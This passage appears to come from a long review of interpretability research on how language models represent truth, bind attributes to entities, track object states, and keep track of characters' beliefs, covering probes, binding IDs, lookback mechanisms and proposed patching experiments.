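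Shanahan and colleagues explain factual mistakes in the same way. Suppose a model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it says that France are the champions. In their view, the model is playing a knowledgeable person who speaks from the standpoint of 2018, and it doesn't literally believe that France are the champions.

They limited their account to base models, which are trained only to predict text, and said it was unclear how further training would affect it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the account largely still holds after further training. In their view, this training refines one character, the Assistant, and it makes more sense to ascribe beliefs to this character than to the network. They are unsure how completely this explains AI assistants' behavior.

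Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to inferring how a system works from what it is trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not for true beliefs, yet people track the truth in some areas because it is useful. Tracking the truth could also help a model predict text.

### How a truth direction could help prediction

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) give an early account of how tracking what a text supports might be useful. They suggest that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style, and that a model can infer from the context which kind of source it is reading. In Alpaca, a small chatbot, a probe given only the activations for a question could predict somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Training Alpaca on truthful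 answers to some questions also raised its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%.

Style alone could explain such results. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, therefore built a toy world without style, in which true statements occur with true ones and false with false. Every training text has four parts:

x y x′ y′

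Here x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are their attributes. Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, the text is reliable and both attributes are correct, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Otherwise, the generator picks both attributes at random from n possibilities.

Suppose a model has memorized the correct attributes and has to predict y′. If the text began "capital of France, Rome", it is unreliable, and "British" is no more likely than any other attribute. If it began with "Paris", "British" is almost certain. The benefit of knowing whether the text is reliable follows in three steps:

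1. A model that ignores reliability does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/n and each of the others (1 − ρ)/n.
2. A model that knows the reliability has a prediction loss of 0 on reliable texts and log₂ n on unreliable ones, or (1 − ρ) log₂ n on average.
3. As n grows, the difference between the two losses approaches H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The saving is 1 bit per text when half the texts are reliable, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

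Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a transformer with a single layer can detect reliability. After reading x and y, the network adds its stored answer for x and subtracts the attribute that it actually read. If we simplify by giving both the same weight β, and write u for the vector that stands for an attribute, the result is

β(u_g(x) − u_y)

The two terms cancel when y is correct, but when y is wrong, both remain and make the activation longer. The network then rescales every activation to a standard length, so leftover terms reduce the share that belongs to the prediction for x′. The network therefore predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true statement than after a false one. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate the two cases.

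The order of learning matters for the fourth view. With ρ = 0.99, the network memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, and at that point it predicted them even in unreliable texts. The truth direction emerged only after about 7,500 batches. When every text was reliable, a network that had to learn all its parts never developed a truth direction, although a simplified version with fixed attention did.

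### The evidence from larger models

The account depends on false statements clustering in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this in news articles where annotators had labeled each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. Of the events labeled as certain either way, about 2% had not happened, and two of these appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support because the labels apply to events, not assertions. A true sentence, such as "The bridge did not collapse," can mention an event that didn't happen.

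The experiments on models are more convincing. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences about real facts, either both true or both false, also memorized the facts first and developed a truth direction later. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, which was trained in the ordinary way, the correct answer to a question about someone's language was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations tended to make the correct answer more likely again, so the direction affects what the model writes.

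They also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. Between step 3,000 and the end of training, its recall of facts rose from 24% to 88%, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true improved from 0.59 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The two rose together rather than in separate phases, and the researchers found no evidence that rescaling produced the truth direction, so large models may detect reliability in some other way.

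Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output. The Llama experiment provides evidence of use but little evidence of uniformity, because it covered only one kind of fact. Accuracy can't settle whether a representation is belief-like, because it doesn't solve Marks and Tegmark's problem of telling "true" from "commonly believed". Coherence, which some unsupervised probes rely on, has a similar weakness.

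### Does judging a text require a record of the facts?

The co-occurrence account makes the fourth view precise, but it also supports an objection to it. The toy network can't identify "capital of France, Rome" as unreliable unless it has already stored "Paris", and it checks every text against this stored answer. The estimate of reliability therefore seems to depend on an earlier record of what is actual. Shanahan and colleagues' own account relies on something similar, since it explains an honest character's false statement by "incorrect information encoded in its weights".

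The reply shows that the toy network has a record that doesn't depend on the current text, but not that the record is of what is actual. The network stores "Paris" because that attribute appeared most often with "capital of France" in training, and the false attributes are random, so there is no consistent false answer to learn. But in Andreas's encyclopedia, the false beliefs are as regular as the true ones. A network trained on it can identify an author by learning which propositions occur together, without favoring the true ones or the false ones.

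Joshi and colleagues found something similar using toy arithmetic in which each symbol had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Some sources mostly used the true meanings and others mostly the false ones. Probes could recover both answers from the network's activations, whichever kind of source an equation came from. Their accuracy was 92% to 100% for the true answer, 79% to 96% for the false one, and below 50% for an unrelated answer. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that suits the source.

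*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) also found that the regularity of errors matters. Krestnikov trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all the wrong ones the generator could produce. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, although smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%. The pattern also held in models with up to 3 billion parameters, but models did prefer the truth to one false rule of a different design. When consistent errors outnumbered correct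 solutions by three to two, the model preferred the error in 72% of pairs.

So the reply works best against scattered mistakes and worst against systematic ones, such as a widely shared myth or an outdated theory. But real text has a feature that supports the reply and that these toy worlds leave out. People who disagree about one thing usually agree about thousands of others, because they live in the same world. The most efficient way to predict all of them may be a single shared model of that world, plus a record of where each person departs from it. Marks and colleagues also point out that developers reward accurate answers in later training, so truth is no longer merely a means to prediction. A defender of the fourth view can answer that this only makes the Assistant a more accurate character.

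The model has no record of where Ann's key actually is, because no training text contains that fact. It can only compare what Ann thinks with what the narrator says. For a story like Ann's, the narrator's version plays the same role as Fauconnier's base space, so the two views are hard to tell apart. They would differ more over a story whose narrator says that Paris is in Italy, because the model might also keep its stored answer that Paris is in France. Experiments on role-play and long conversations examine whether it does.

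### Four predictions about Ann's key

The co-occurrence account also predicts an error that the other views give no reason to expect. The toy network compares a subject with an attribute but cannot check whether they fall under "thinks". If a large model does the same, "Ann thinks the capital of France is Rome" should make it less confident in the narrator's next statement, even though the narrator has said nothing false. One could test this by putting either that sentence or "The capital of France is Rome" before a factual question and comparing the effects. A model that separates embedded from actual content should be less affected by the sentence about Ann. Ravfogel and colleagues used only plain assertions, so their results don't show whether Llama separates the two.

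| View | What changes under "Ann thinks" | Is there a privileged actual reading? | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words change what they stand for | "The key" stands for a way of thinking about the key | Yes, since words outside the report refer to actual things | Swapping two descriptions of the key in reports of Ann's belief |
| Sets of possible worlds | The world index changes, and the code for the content stays the same | Not required, since "actual" can be one more setting of the index | Answering for the wrong world, or crediting Ann with everything her beliefs entail |
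| Linked mental spaces | The drawer goes into a space for Ann's beliefs | Yes, the base space, though it holds the speaker's version of reality | Content leaking between Ann's space and the base, especially when the text leaves the conflict unstated |
| What the text supports | Ann, and not the narrator, vouches for the drawer | No, only the versions held by the narrator and the characters | Following a consistently false text, or doubting the narrator because Ann is wrong |

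## How models tie attributes to entities, and whether the tie says which situation it belongs to

The four views differ on what happens to a clause under "Ann thinks", but all of them require a network that can connect the key with the drawer. This is difficult even in plain text. To understand "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", a reader has to remember which country goes with which person, which psychologists call the binding problem. A model can't rely on facts recalled from training, because Alice may live in Thailand in the next text, so it must store the connection in the activations it computes while reading.

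### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract label, which they call a binding ID. For example, the entity Alice and her attribute France have ID 0, while Bob and Thailand have ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country with the same ID.

They tested the proposal mainly on LLaMA-30B, an early model from Meta. In the texts, Alice lives in the capital city of France, and the model had to name the city.

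If the proposal is right, the activations at "France" contain all that the model uses about Alice's country, namely which country it is and its ID. Suppose another text begins with someone who lives in Chile. Copying the activations at "Chile" over those at "France" should make the model answer that Alice lives in Santiago and Bob still lives in Bangkok, because the first country has ID 0 in both texts. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability, and their patches had the predicted effect. When they replaced both the first person and the first country, the model answered correctly about the new person. Asked about the original person, it gave all the answers roughly equal probability.

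The proposal also implies that the model finds Bob's country by its ID, not by the word's position. Transformers use a separate code for each token's position, and Feng and Steinhardt edited this code until the two people had traded places. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect because the model slightly favored whichever country came later, no matter who lived there. The lookup therefore depends little on the tokens' positions, but the ID itself may still record which pair the text mentioned first.

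### Exchanging the binding vectors

The central experiment assumes that an ID is a vector that the model adds to the content:

activation = content vector + binding vector

Let f stand for content. Let e₀ and e₁ be the binding vectors for the two people, and a₀ and a₁ those for the two countries. The text about Alice and Bob then gives

- Alice: f(Alice) + e₀
- France: f(France) + a₀
- Bob: f(Bob) + e₁
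- Thailand: f(Thailand) + a₁

The exchange works as follows:

1. Average the activations at the second country over many texts, and subtract the average at the first country. The countries vary at random, so their contents cancel out and leave d = a₁ − a₀.
2. Add d to France, which gives f(France) + a₀ + (a₁ − a₀) = f(France) + a₁. France now carries Bob's ID.
3. Subtract d from Thailand, which gives f(Thailand) + a₁ − (a₁ − a₀) = f(Thailand) + a₀. Thailand now carries Alice's ID.
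4. Ask where Alice lives. The model should look for a country with ID 0, find Thailand, and answer "Bangkok".
5. Exchange e₀ and e₁ in the same way. Alice now carries ID 1, which matches France, so the answer should be "Paris" again.

The table shows how often LLaMA-30B gave the answer that fits the original text, after a correction for its general preference for some answers.

| What the researchers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
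|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' binding vectors | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's binding vectors | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With two possible answers, a model guessing at random would score about 0.5. A score near 0 means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depends on the vector's direction, not its length.

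Binding vectors also carry over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the binding information from the texts about capitals, using three pairs, and added vectors from other texts. Chance accuracy was 0.33. Vectors from a task about colored shapes restored accuracy to 0.71 and those from a task about fruit to 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the task's own vectors. Vectors from short biographies raised it only to 0.47. The binding ID mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and it worked more reliably in larger ones. However, on one question-answering task, a model bound attributes in a different way.

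### Finding one entry among twenty

Feng and Steinhardt's texts contained only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used up to 20 groups of entities and found that models combine several ways of locating the right one. In a short example of the method, the original text has four clauses, each naming a person and what that person loves, and ends with a question about Tim. The patch comes from a second text, which pairs some of the people with different things and contains a question about Ann.

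| Clause | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann: ale | Joe: ale |
| Second | Joe: jam | Ann: pie |
| Third | Pete: pie | Pete: jam |
| Fourth | Tim: tea | Tim: tea |

The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the original. The model's new answer then shows what that activation contained:

- "Jam" means that it contained a position. Ann's clause comes second in the second text, and the second clause of the original is about jam.
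- "Ale" means that it contained the name "Ann", since Ann loves ale in the original. This is lexical retrieval.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the word "pie" itself. This is reflexive retrieval.

A model that processes text from left to right needs reflexive retrieval, even though it looks redundant. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because "tea" comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name marked with "tea" and must first get a pointer to "Tim" in some other way.

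The patch appears to contain a pointer rather than the finished answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text never mentions. The patch no longer produced the second text's answer, presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. A patch one layer later did make the model answer "cod", so by that layer the model had turned the pointer into a word.

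Across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, position worked well for the first and last groups but poorly for those in the middle. There it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2-2B, and many of the others were near misses from neighboring groups. The researchers summarized the mixture in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

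The groups that position, name and pointer select are p, l and r. N is a bell curve centered on p, and it is widest when p is a group in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w come from fitting the formula to the model's behavior. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 scored by giving every group the same probability.

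So what Feng and Steinhardt saw in short texts is part of a more complicated system. This matters for embedded content because researchers could mistake the order of mention for a record of who believes what. In Ann's text, a vector that separates "drawer" from "safe" may show only that the drawer was mentioned first.

### Boxes whose contents change

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, tested whether models can keep track of objects as they are moved. Each text describes seven boxes, followed by up to 12 instructions such as "Move the book into Box 2" or "Remove the car from Box 1". The model then has to list everything in a given box.

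GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. Only the GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had also trained on code, did much better than a baseline that guessed from objects mentioned together with the box. After seven changes to a box, the best of them still listed its contents correctly more than 25% of the time. Kim and Schuster suggest that code helps because a programmer has to track the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open models and also found a benefit from training on code.

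Kim and Schuster also reexamined the experiment in which Li, Nye and Andreas read beaker contents from T5's activations. In 87.6% of cases, the beaker either still had its original contents or ended up empty, so a probe could succeed without combining several steps. In the remaining cases, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time. This leaves much less evidence for file cards in those models than the overall score of about 75% suggested.

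Newer models do far better, though the score depends heavily on the task. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested people and models on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. People chose the right final location 79.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell as the number of objects and moves grew. Pythia models reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made almost no mistakes at any level of difficulty. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because people had 40 seconds to read a story before the question came, while a transformer can attend to every earlier word as it answers. The task also involves locating only one object, which may be easier than listing everything in a box.

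In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on a version of the box task. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model was right 91.5% of the time after one change to the box but only 55.3% after seven. Without examples or instructions, its accuracy after one change was 28.8%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the limits of the strongest systems of late 2026.

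### No running record

Tang and colleagues tested whether CodeLlama-13B updates a record of all the boxes after each instruction, as a person might. They trained probes on the model's internal state just before it names the contents of a box. Probes that predicted where every object was were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%, where chance was about 50%, but many of the objects they placed in the box were not there. The model seems to gather information about one box when asked about it, rather than maintain a record of all seven.

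In the setting that Tang and colleagues studied, CodeLlama listed a box's full contents correctly less than 30% of the time. This weakens the evidence, because a model that does the task badly may not show how a good one does it. But the probes gave the same pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, which is much better at the task.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion with patching. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and an instruction then swaps the two. A model could rewrite both entries at once, giving the sock the binding ID of Box R. Or it could leave the entries alone and, when asked about Box R, look up the ID of Box S instead:

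- Before the question: R and rabbit carry ID 0, and S and sock carry ID 1.
- When the question asks about R: redirect 0 to 1, and fetch the object with ID 1.

Four models from the Gemma and Llama families appeared to do the latter. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. The researchers then took a text with a different arrangement and copied only the attention patterns of some of these heads from it. The score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79, while in a control condition the score for an object from the other text rose by 0.26. So these heads carry information about where to find the object, and a later step retrieves the object itself.

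CodeLlama handles removing an object more crudely than adding one. It adds an object by a process much like the one that *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied in LLaMA-7B, using boxes whose contents never change. When the text describes a jar being removed from Box 2, the model attaches a "removed" tag to the jar. Tang and colleagues could also read the removal from the activation at the box's number, but erasing that information there had no effect. The model listed the jar again only when they erased the information at "jar". The tag that the model uses therefore records that the jar was removed but not from which box.

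This predicts that if two boxes each contain a pill and the text describes removing the pill from one, the model may wrongly remove the pill from the other as well. CodeLlama made this mistake in 56% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 27%. When the text described taking an object out and then putting it into another box, CodeLlama made the same kind of error in 62% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 1%, so the larger model has a better method for at least some of these texts.

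### Cells and slots

In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm," both cities are tied to Sean, so labeling each city only as Sean's wouldn't distinguish his birthplace from his home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B use something like a table. In the activations at an attribute, one direction encodes the entity's number and another encodes the relation's number, so "Perm" is in the cell for the first person and the second relation. Shifting an activation toward the next cell along either direction made the model favor the attribute in that cell, while disturbing activations in random directions had little effect.

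The only coordinates of this table are the entity and the relation. In one set of texts, Bob works as a coach but hates being a guard. Attributes with similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar coordinates, while those with "hates being" were further away. A model could conceivably also treat "Ann thinks it is in" as a relation between a key and a place, and so store a belief without a separate code for beliefs.

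Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked in *Slot Machines* whether one token can hold information about two entities. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or bravery. With a probe on the activations at one character's description, they could read both that character's trait and the previous character's, along nearly unrelated directions. They call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

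The model used the prior-entity slot to work out who came after whom and whether neighboring entities had conflicting traits. It did not use the slot to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", although a probe could read the answer from it.

They also had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters, and found no fixed slot for either speaker, although one slot held older characters described by whoever was currently speaking. If models sorted information by who supplied it, one might expect a slot for each speaker, so this is evidence against a permanent record for each source. The evidence is weak because the two speakers described different characters and never disagreed about one, so keeping their versions apart would have been of little use.

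A harder task attaches two facts to the same word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Many models that were almost perfect when the facts came in four separate sentences got these wrong, and Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly got them right, so newer models may bind in ways that the open ones do not. Belief reports can take the same form. In "Ann thinks, and Ben doubts, that the key is in the drawer," a model has to tie one location to two people's attitudes.

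### What a binding vector leaves open

Every text in these experiments states its facts directly, without attributing them to a person's beliefs or a novel. A binding vector shows that France goes with Alice, but it doesn't show whether that connection is a belief, a supposition or a fact. The same vector might tie Alice to France in "Carol imagines that Alice lives in France." Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers fit it, but they note that this is only a convenient way of speaking.

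The results fit Heim's file cards and Kamp's boxes fairly well. A binding ID plays the same role as the number on a card or the letter x in a list of conditions, and Dai and colleagues compare their table with Kamp's notation. The absence of a running record doesn't count against Kamp's account, because his boxes grow by adding conditions and can leave the reader to work out the current state later. But the mental-space view differs from a plain list of facts by having an inner box for what Ann thinks, and none of these experiments required one.

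Tang and colleagues' probing results fit the possible-worlds view less well. A possible world specifies where every object is, but the models seemed to compute the contents of one box at a time. A defender of the view can keep it by rejecting the bridging assumption.

The experiments barely test the other two views. Each entity has one name throughout, so the results can't depend on which guise an entity appears under. The speakers in the texts also never disagree, so a model that tracks what the text supports would store the same pairs as a model that tracks what is actual.

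A model that uses the "removed" tag could fail when a text describes more than one situation. Suppose the hat is in the box, but Ann wrongly thinks that Ben has taken it out. If the model puts the same tag on "hat" whether the removal happened or Ann only believes it did, it will leave the hat out when asked what is really in the box. Ann's belief would then leak into the base space because of a shortcut that works well on text that describes only one situation.

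### Moving a fact from one context to another

A situation marker would be a further component that all the facts in one belief or story share. If it is additive, the activation at a location would be

activation = content + binding vector for the entity + marker for the situation

Finding one requires a text with two embedded contexts that conflict about the same things, such as "Ann thinks the key is in the drawer and the coin is in the cup. Ben thinks the key is in the safe and the coin is in the jar." The coin is needed because, with only a key, the model could tie the drawer directly to Ann, just as it ties France to Alice, and a patch would only repeat Feng and Steinhardt's result.

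Researchers could estimate the difference between the two markers by comparing texts in which Ben comes first with texts in which Ann does, looking at the same place in each, so that order cancels out. They would then add the difference to "drawer" and subtract it from "safe". If the model has situation markers, the answers should change as follows:

| Question | Before the patch | After the patch |
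|---|---|---|
| Where does Ann think the key is? | drawer | safe |
| Where does Ben think the key is? | safe | drawer |
| Where does Ann think the coin is? | cup | cup |
| Where does Ben think the coin is? | jar | jar |

Exchanging the binding vectors of "drawer" and "cup" should instead put Ann's key in the cup and her coin in the drawer, without changing Ben's beliefs. If both patches work, the model has separate codes for what a fact is about and whose version it belongs to.

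The second code could still be just the name "Ann". A text in which Ann thinks the key is in the drawer but dreamt that it was in the safe would test this, because her name goes with both locations. The patch should also work for colors. Otherwise, the marker may be just one of Dai and colleagues' relations.

The most informative version replaces Ben's belief with a plain statement that the key is in the safe. A successful patch would make the model treat the drawer as the key's actual location, so it should expect anyone who opens the drawer to find the key. If models track only what a text supports, the narrator is just another source, and this patch should be as easy as one between Ann and Ben. If patching worked easily between Ann and Ben but not between Ann and the narrator, that would be evidence for a special base space. The arithmetic can't show whether plain statements have their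 own marker or none at all, because it recovers only differences between markers.

Some experiments come close to testing whether a stored fact is tied to a particular situation. In Steele, Wen and Han's experiments with colored cups, patches changed either the color or which version the model reported, but none moved a stored color from Anna's belief into reality. *Context Is King* (2026) gave models an order that conflicted with the one they had learned in training, then replaced one item's activation with another's and checked whether the model named the new item's successor in the imposed order. But each patch came from a run on the same prompt, so it changed which item the question was about, not which of the two orders a stored fact belonged to.

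A failed patch at "drawer" would leave open whether the model tracks whose belief it is. Oh and Demberg's models kept the stored entries unchanged and redirected the search when they reached the question. A model might handle beliefs the same way, storing "drawer" without a marker and using Ann's name in the question to find the sentence that contains it. In that case, copying the attention patterns should change whose belief the model reports, even if no change to the stored location does.

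## How models keep track of who believes what

A language model can answer questions about a character's beliefs by labeling what each character did and looking up the right label when asked. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in Meta's Llama-3-70B. They wrote a set of simple stories called CausalToM, in which two characters each fill a container. ("ToM" is short for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think.) In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee.

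The researchers then asked questions such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" In the basic version, neither character knows what the other has done, so the right answer for Carla and the cup is "coffee". For Carla and the jar it is "unknown", which the prompt told the model to answer in such cases.

### One story through the lookbacks

The model uses ordering IDs, which record whether a character, object or state came first or second in the story. Like the binding IDs that link Alice to France, they let the model connect things without comparing the words themselves.

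The model uses these IDs in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It makes two copies of an ID. One copy, the address, stays beside information that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that information. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and fetches the information stored there. This works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half on the coat and the other in the owner's pocket.

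For the question about Carla and the cup, the process has five steps:

1. Bob, the jar and the beer each get the ID "first" for their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get "second". The activations at the characters and containers hold these IDs in layers 20 to 34.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at "coffee" also holds copies of Carla's ID and the cup's ID. These copies are the address.
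3. The question names Carla and the cup, so the model carries copies of their IDs to the last token of the prompt. These copies are the pointers.
4. In the binding lookback, the model matches the pointers with the address at "coffee". It fetches the ID "second state", not the word "coffee".
5. In the answer lookback, "second state" serves as a new pointer. Between layers 52 and 56, the model matches it with the drink that has this ID and fetches the word "coffee".

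The evidence comes from activation patching, with 80 cases per experiment, all of which the model had answered correctly. To test the last step, the researchers used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activation at the last token of this story into the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation held the answer itself. In layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". Neither story leads to that answer on its own, so the copied activation must have encoded "the first drink", which is tea in the second story but beer in the original.

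Another experiment tested the match between the pointer and the address. The researchers swapped the IDs at the characters and containers while holding the activations at the drinks fixed, and the model named the wrong drink. When they did not hold the drink activations fixed, the swap did not have this effect, as one would expect if the pointer and the address had changed together and still matched.

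A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." If Bob is watching, he should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a visibility ID at this sentence and later uses it to fetch information about the person Bob watched. They took a story in which the answer was "unknown" and patched in activations from a story in which the character could see. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and the tokens after it changed the answer after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they patched both places at once, which suggests that the model was matching a pointer in one with an address in the other. They are less sure what the lookback fetches, but early evidence suggests that it is Carla's ordering ID.

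### A belief space or a longer address?

In this mechanism, Carla and the cup are the two keys that lead to "coffee". Steele and colleagues describe the believer in Prakash and colleagues' account as just "one component of the address". The mechanism doesn't require a separate space for Carla's beliefs. The triple of Carla, cup and coffee could record only what she did, since a person who fills a cup with coffee normally believes that it contains coffee.

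CausalToM can't settle the matter because its characters have no false beliefs. Each container holds one drink throughout, and a character either knows what the drink is or doesn't, so the model never has to keep two conflicting answers about the same container. Prakash and colleagues do report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, a benchmark that includes false beliefs.

The stories are also a weak test of inheritance. Under Fauconnier's default rule, Carla's belief space should inherit the fact that the jar contains beer unless something blocks the inheritance. The model answered "unknown" instead, but the researchers had asked for that answer in the prompt and kept only the cases the model got right.

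Suppose Bob watches Carla with the coffee. If the visibility lookback does fetch Carla's ID, the model answers a question about Bob's beliefs by looking up what it stored about Carla. This would add a step to the lookup, but the model wouldn't need to store a separate copy of the information for each observer.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied false beliefs directly, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In their stories, an object moves while a character either watches or looks away. They compared these with stories about photographs that may no longer match the scene, and with short pieces of Python code. In Python, `b = a.copy()` gives `b` its own copy of the list `a`, so later changes to `a` don't affect `b`. But `b = a` makes `b` a second name for the same list, so `b` changes whenever `a` does.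 A character's belief about the object is like the copy if they look away, and like the second name if they keep watching.

The code task makes the question of inheritance precise by defining whether one version of the facts should change when another does. Sahin and colleagues found a group of attention heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, that signal whether one version should change with the other. A largely different group, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. The pattern of heads that signaled a mismatch was similar across tasks, with a correlation of 0.90 between the belief and code tasks and 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks.

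The signal also carries over from one task to another. The researchers estimated the mismatch direction from photographs and added it while the model answered questions about beliefs. This moved the model's preference toward the other location by 23.2 logits, the scores from which a model computes probabilities. The direction estimated from beliefs moved it by 20.9, and the one from code by 15.6. Transfer was weaker on the code task, where the direction from beliefs had 36% of the effect of the one from code. When the researchers removed the difference between false and true beliefs just before the retrieval heads, those heads shifted their attention from the object's old location to its current one.

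This fits Fauconnier's claim that beliefs and pictures work alike, but it also suggests that the model does not need a belief space in these stories, only the old location, the current location and a switch between them. If the key moves from the drawer to the safe while Ann is away, she believes it is still in the drawer, which is the old location. The switch would not be enough if the key moved from the drawer to the cupboard and then to the safe, with Ann leaving before the first move and Ben leaving between the two. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations that are specific to belief.

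Other results suggest something more than a longer address. In Steele and colleagues' texts about paintings, a probe that separated the painting from reality at "cup" also worked at "bowl", with 88% to 100% accuracy. The model therefore had a marker shared by the things in the painting, as a mental space requires, though a probe can't show that the model uses it. Steele and colleagues also found a sharp separation between "believes" and "used to believe", which suggests the same thing. If the address for "used to believe" were the address for "believes" plus one more component, one might expect the directions that select one context to work partly for the other. They didn't work at all, even though both contexts largely shared their code for the color. However, the method looks for whatever distinguishes the two contexts, so it could have missed a component they share.

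A model can also get a character's belief in different ways and still store it in the same place. Steele and colleagues compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the reader must infer from what a character saw. In models without instruction training, directions that controlled one kind had 74% to 97% of their usual effect on the other. Only the inferred beliefs depended on what the character could see. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing which painter a character had watched changed her inferred belief in 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about what she could see never changed a stated belief. The lookbacks may therefore explain how a model infers a belief, but may not be needed when the text states it.

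Testing a belief that the text never mentions could distinguish a belief space from a longer address. Suppose Ann sees that the safe is green and leaves, and Ben then moves the key. Most readers assume that Ann still thinks the safe is green. If her beliefs have their own space, some patch should change the model's answer about what color Ann thinks the safe is to red, while its answer about the safe's actual color stays green. If the model has no entry for Ann and uses the narrator's instead, any patch to the stored color should change both answers. This fallback would still be a kind of inheritance, but it would not need a separate store.

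### Separate probes for a character and the facts

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, asked whether probes can read both a character's view and the facts from the same activations. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and stories from BigToM. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor either sees this or doesn't. A statement about the pitcher follows the story. One probe predicts whether the statement is true according to Noor, and the other predicts whether it is true according to an all-knowing observer, called the oracle.

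| Does Noor see the swap? | Milk in the statement | True according to Noor | True according to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat | No | No |
| No | Almond | No | Yes |
| No | Oat | Yes | No |

Probes could decode the oracle's view from many attention heads. For the character's view, probes on most heads were no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

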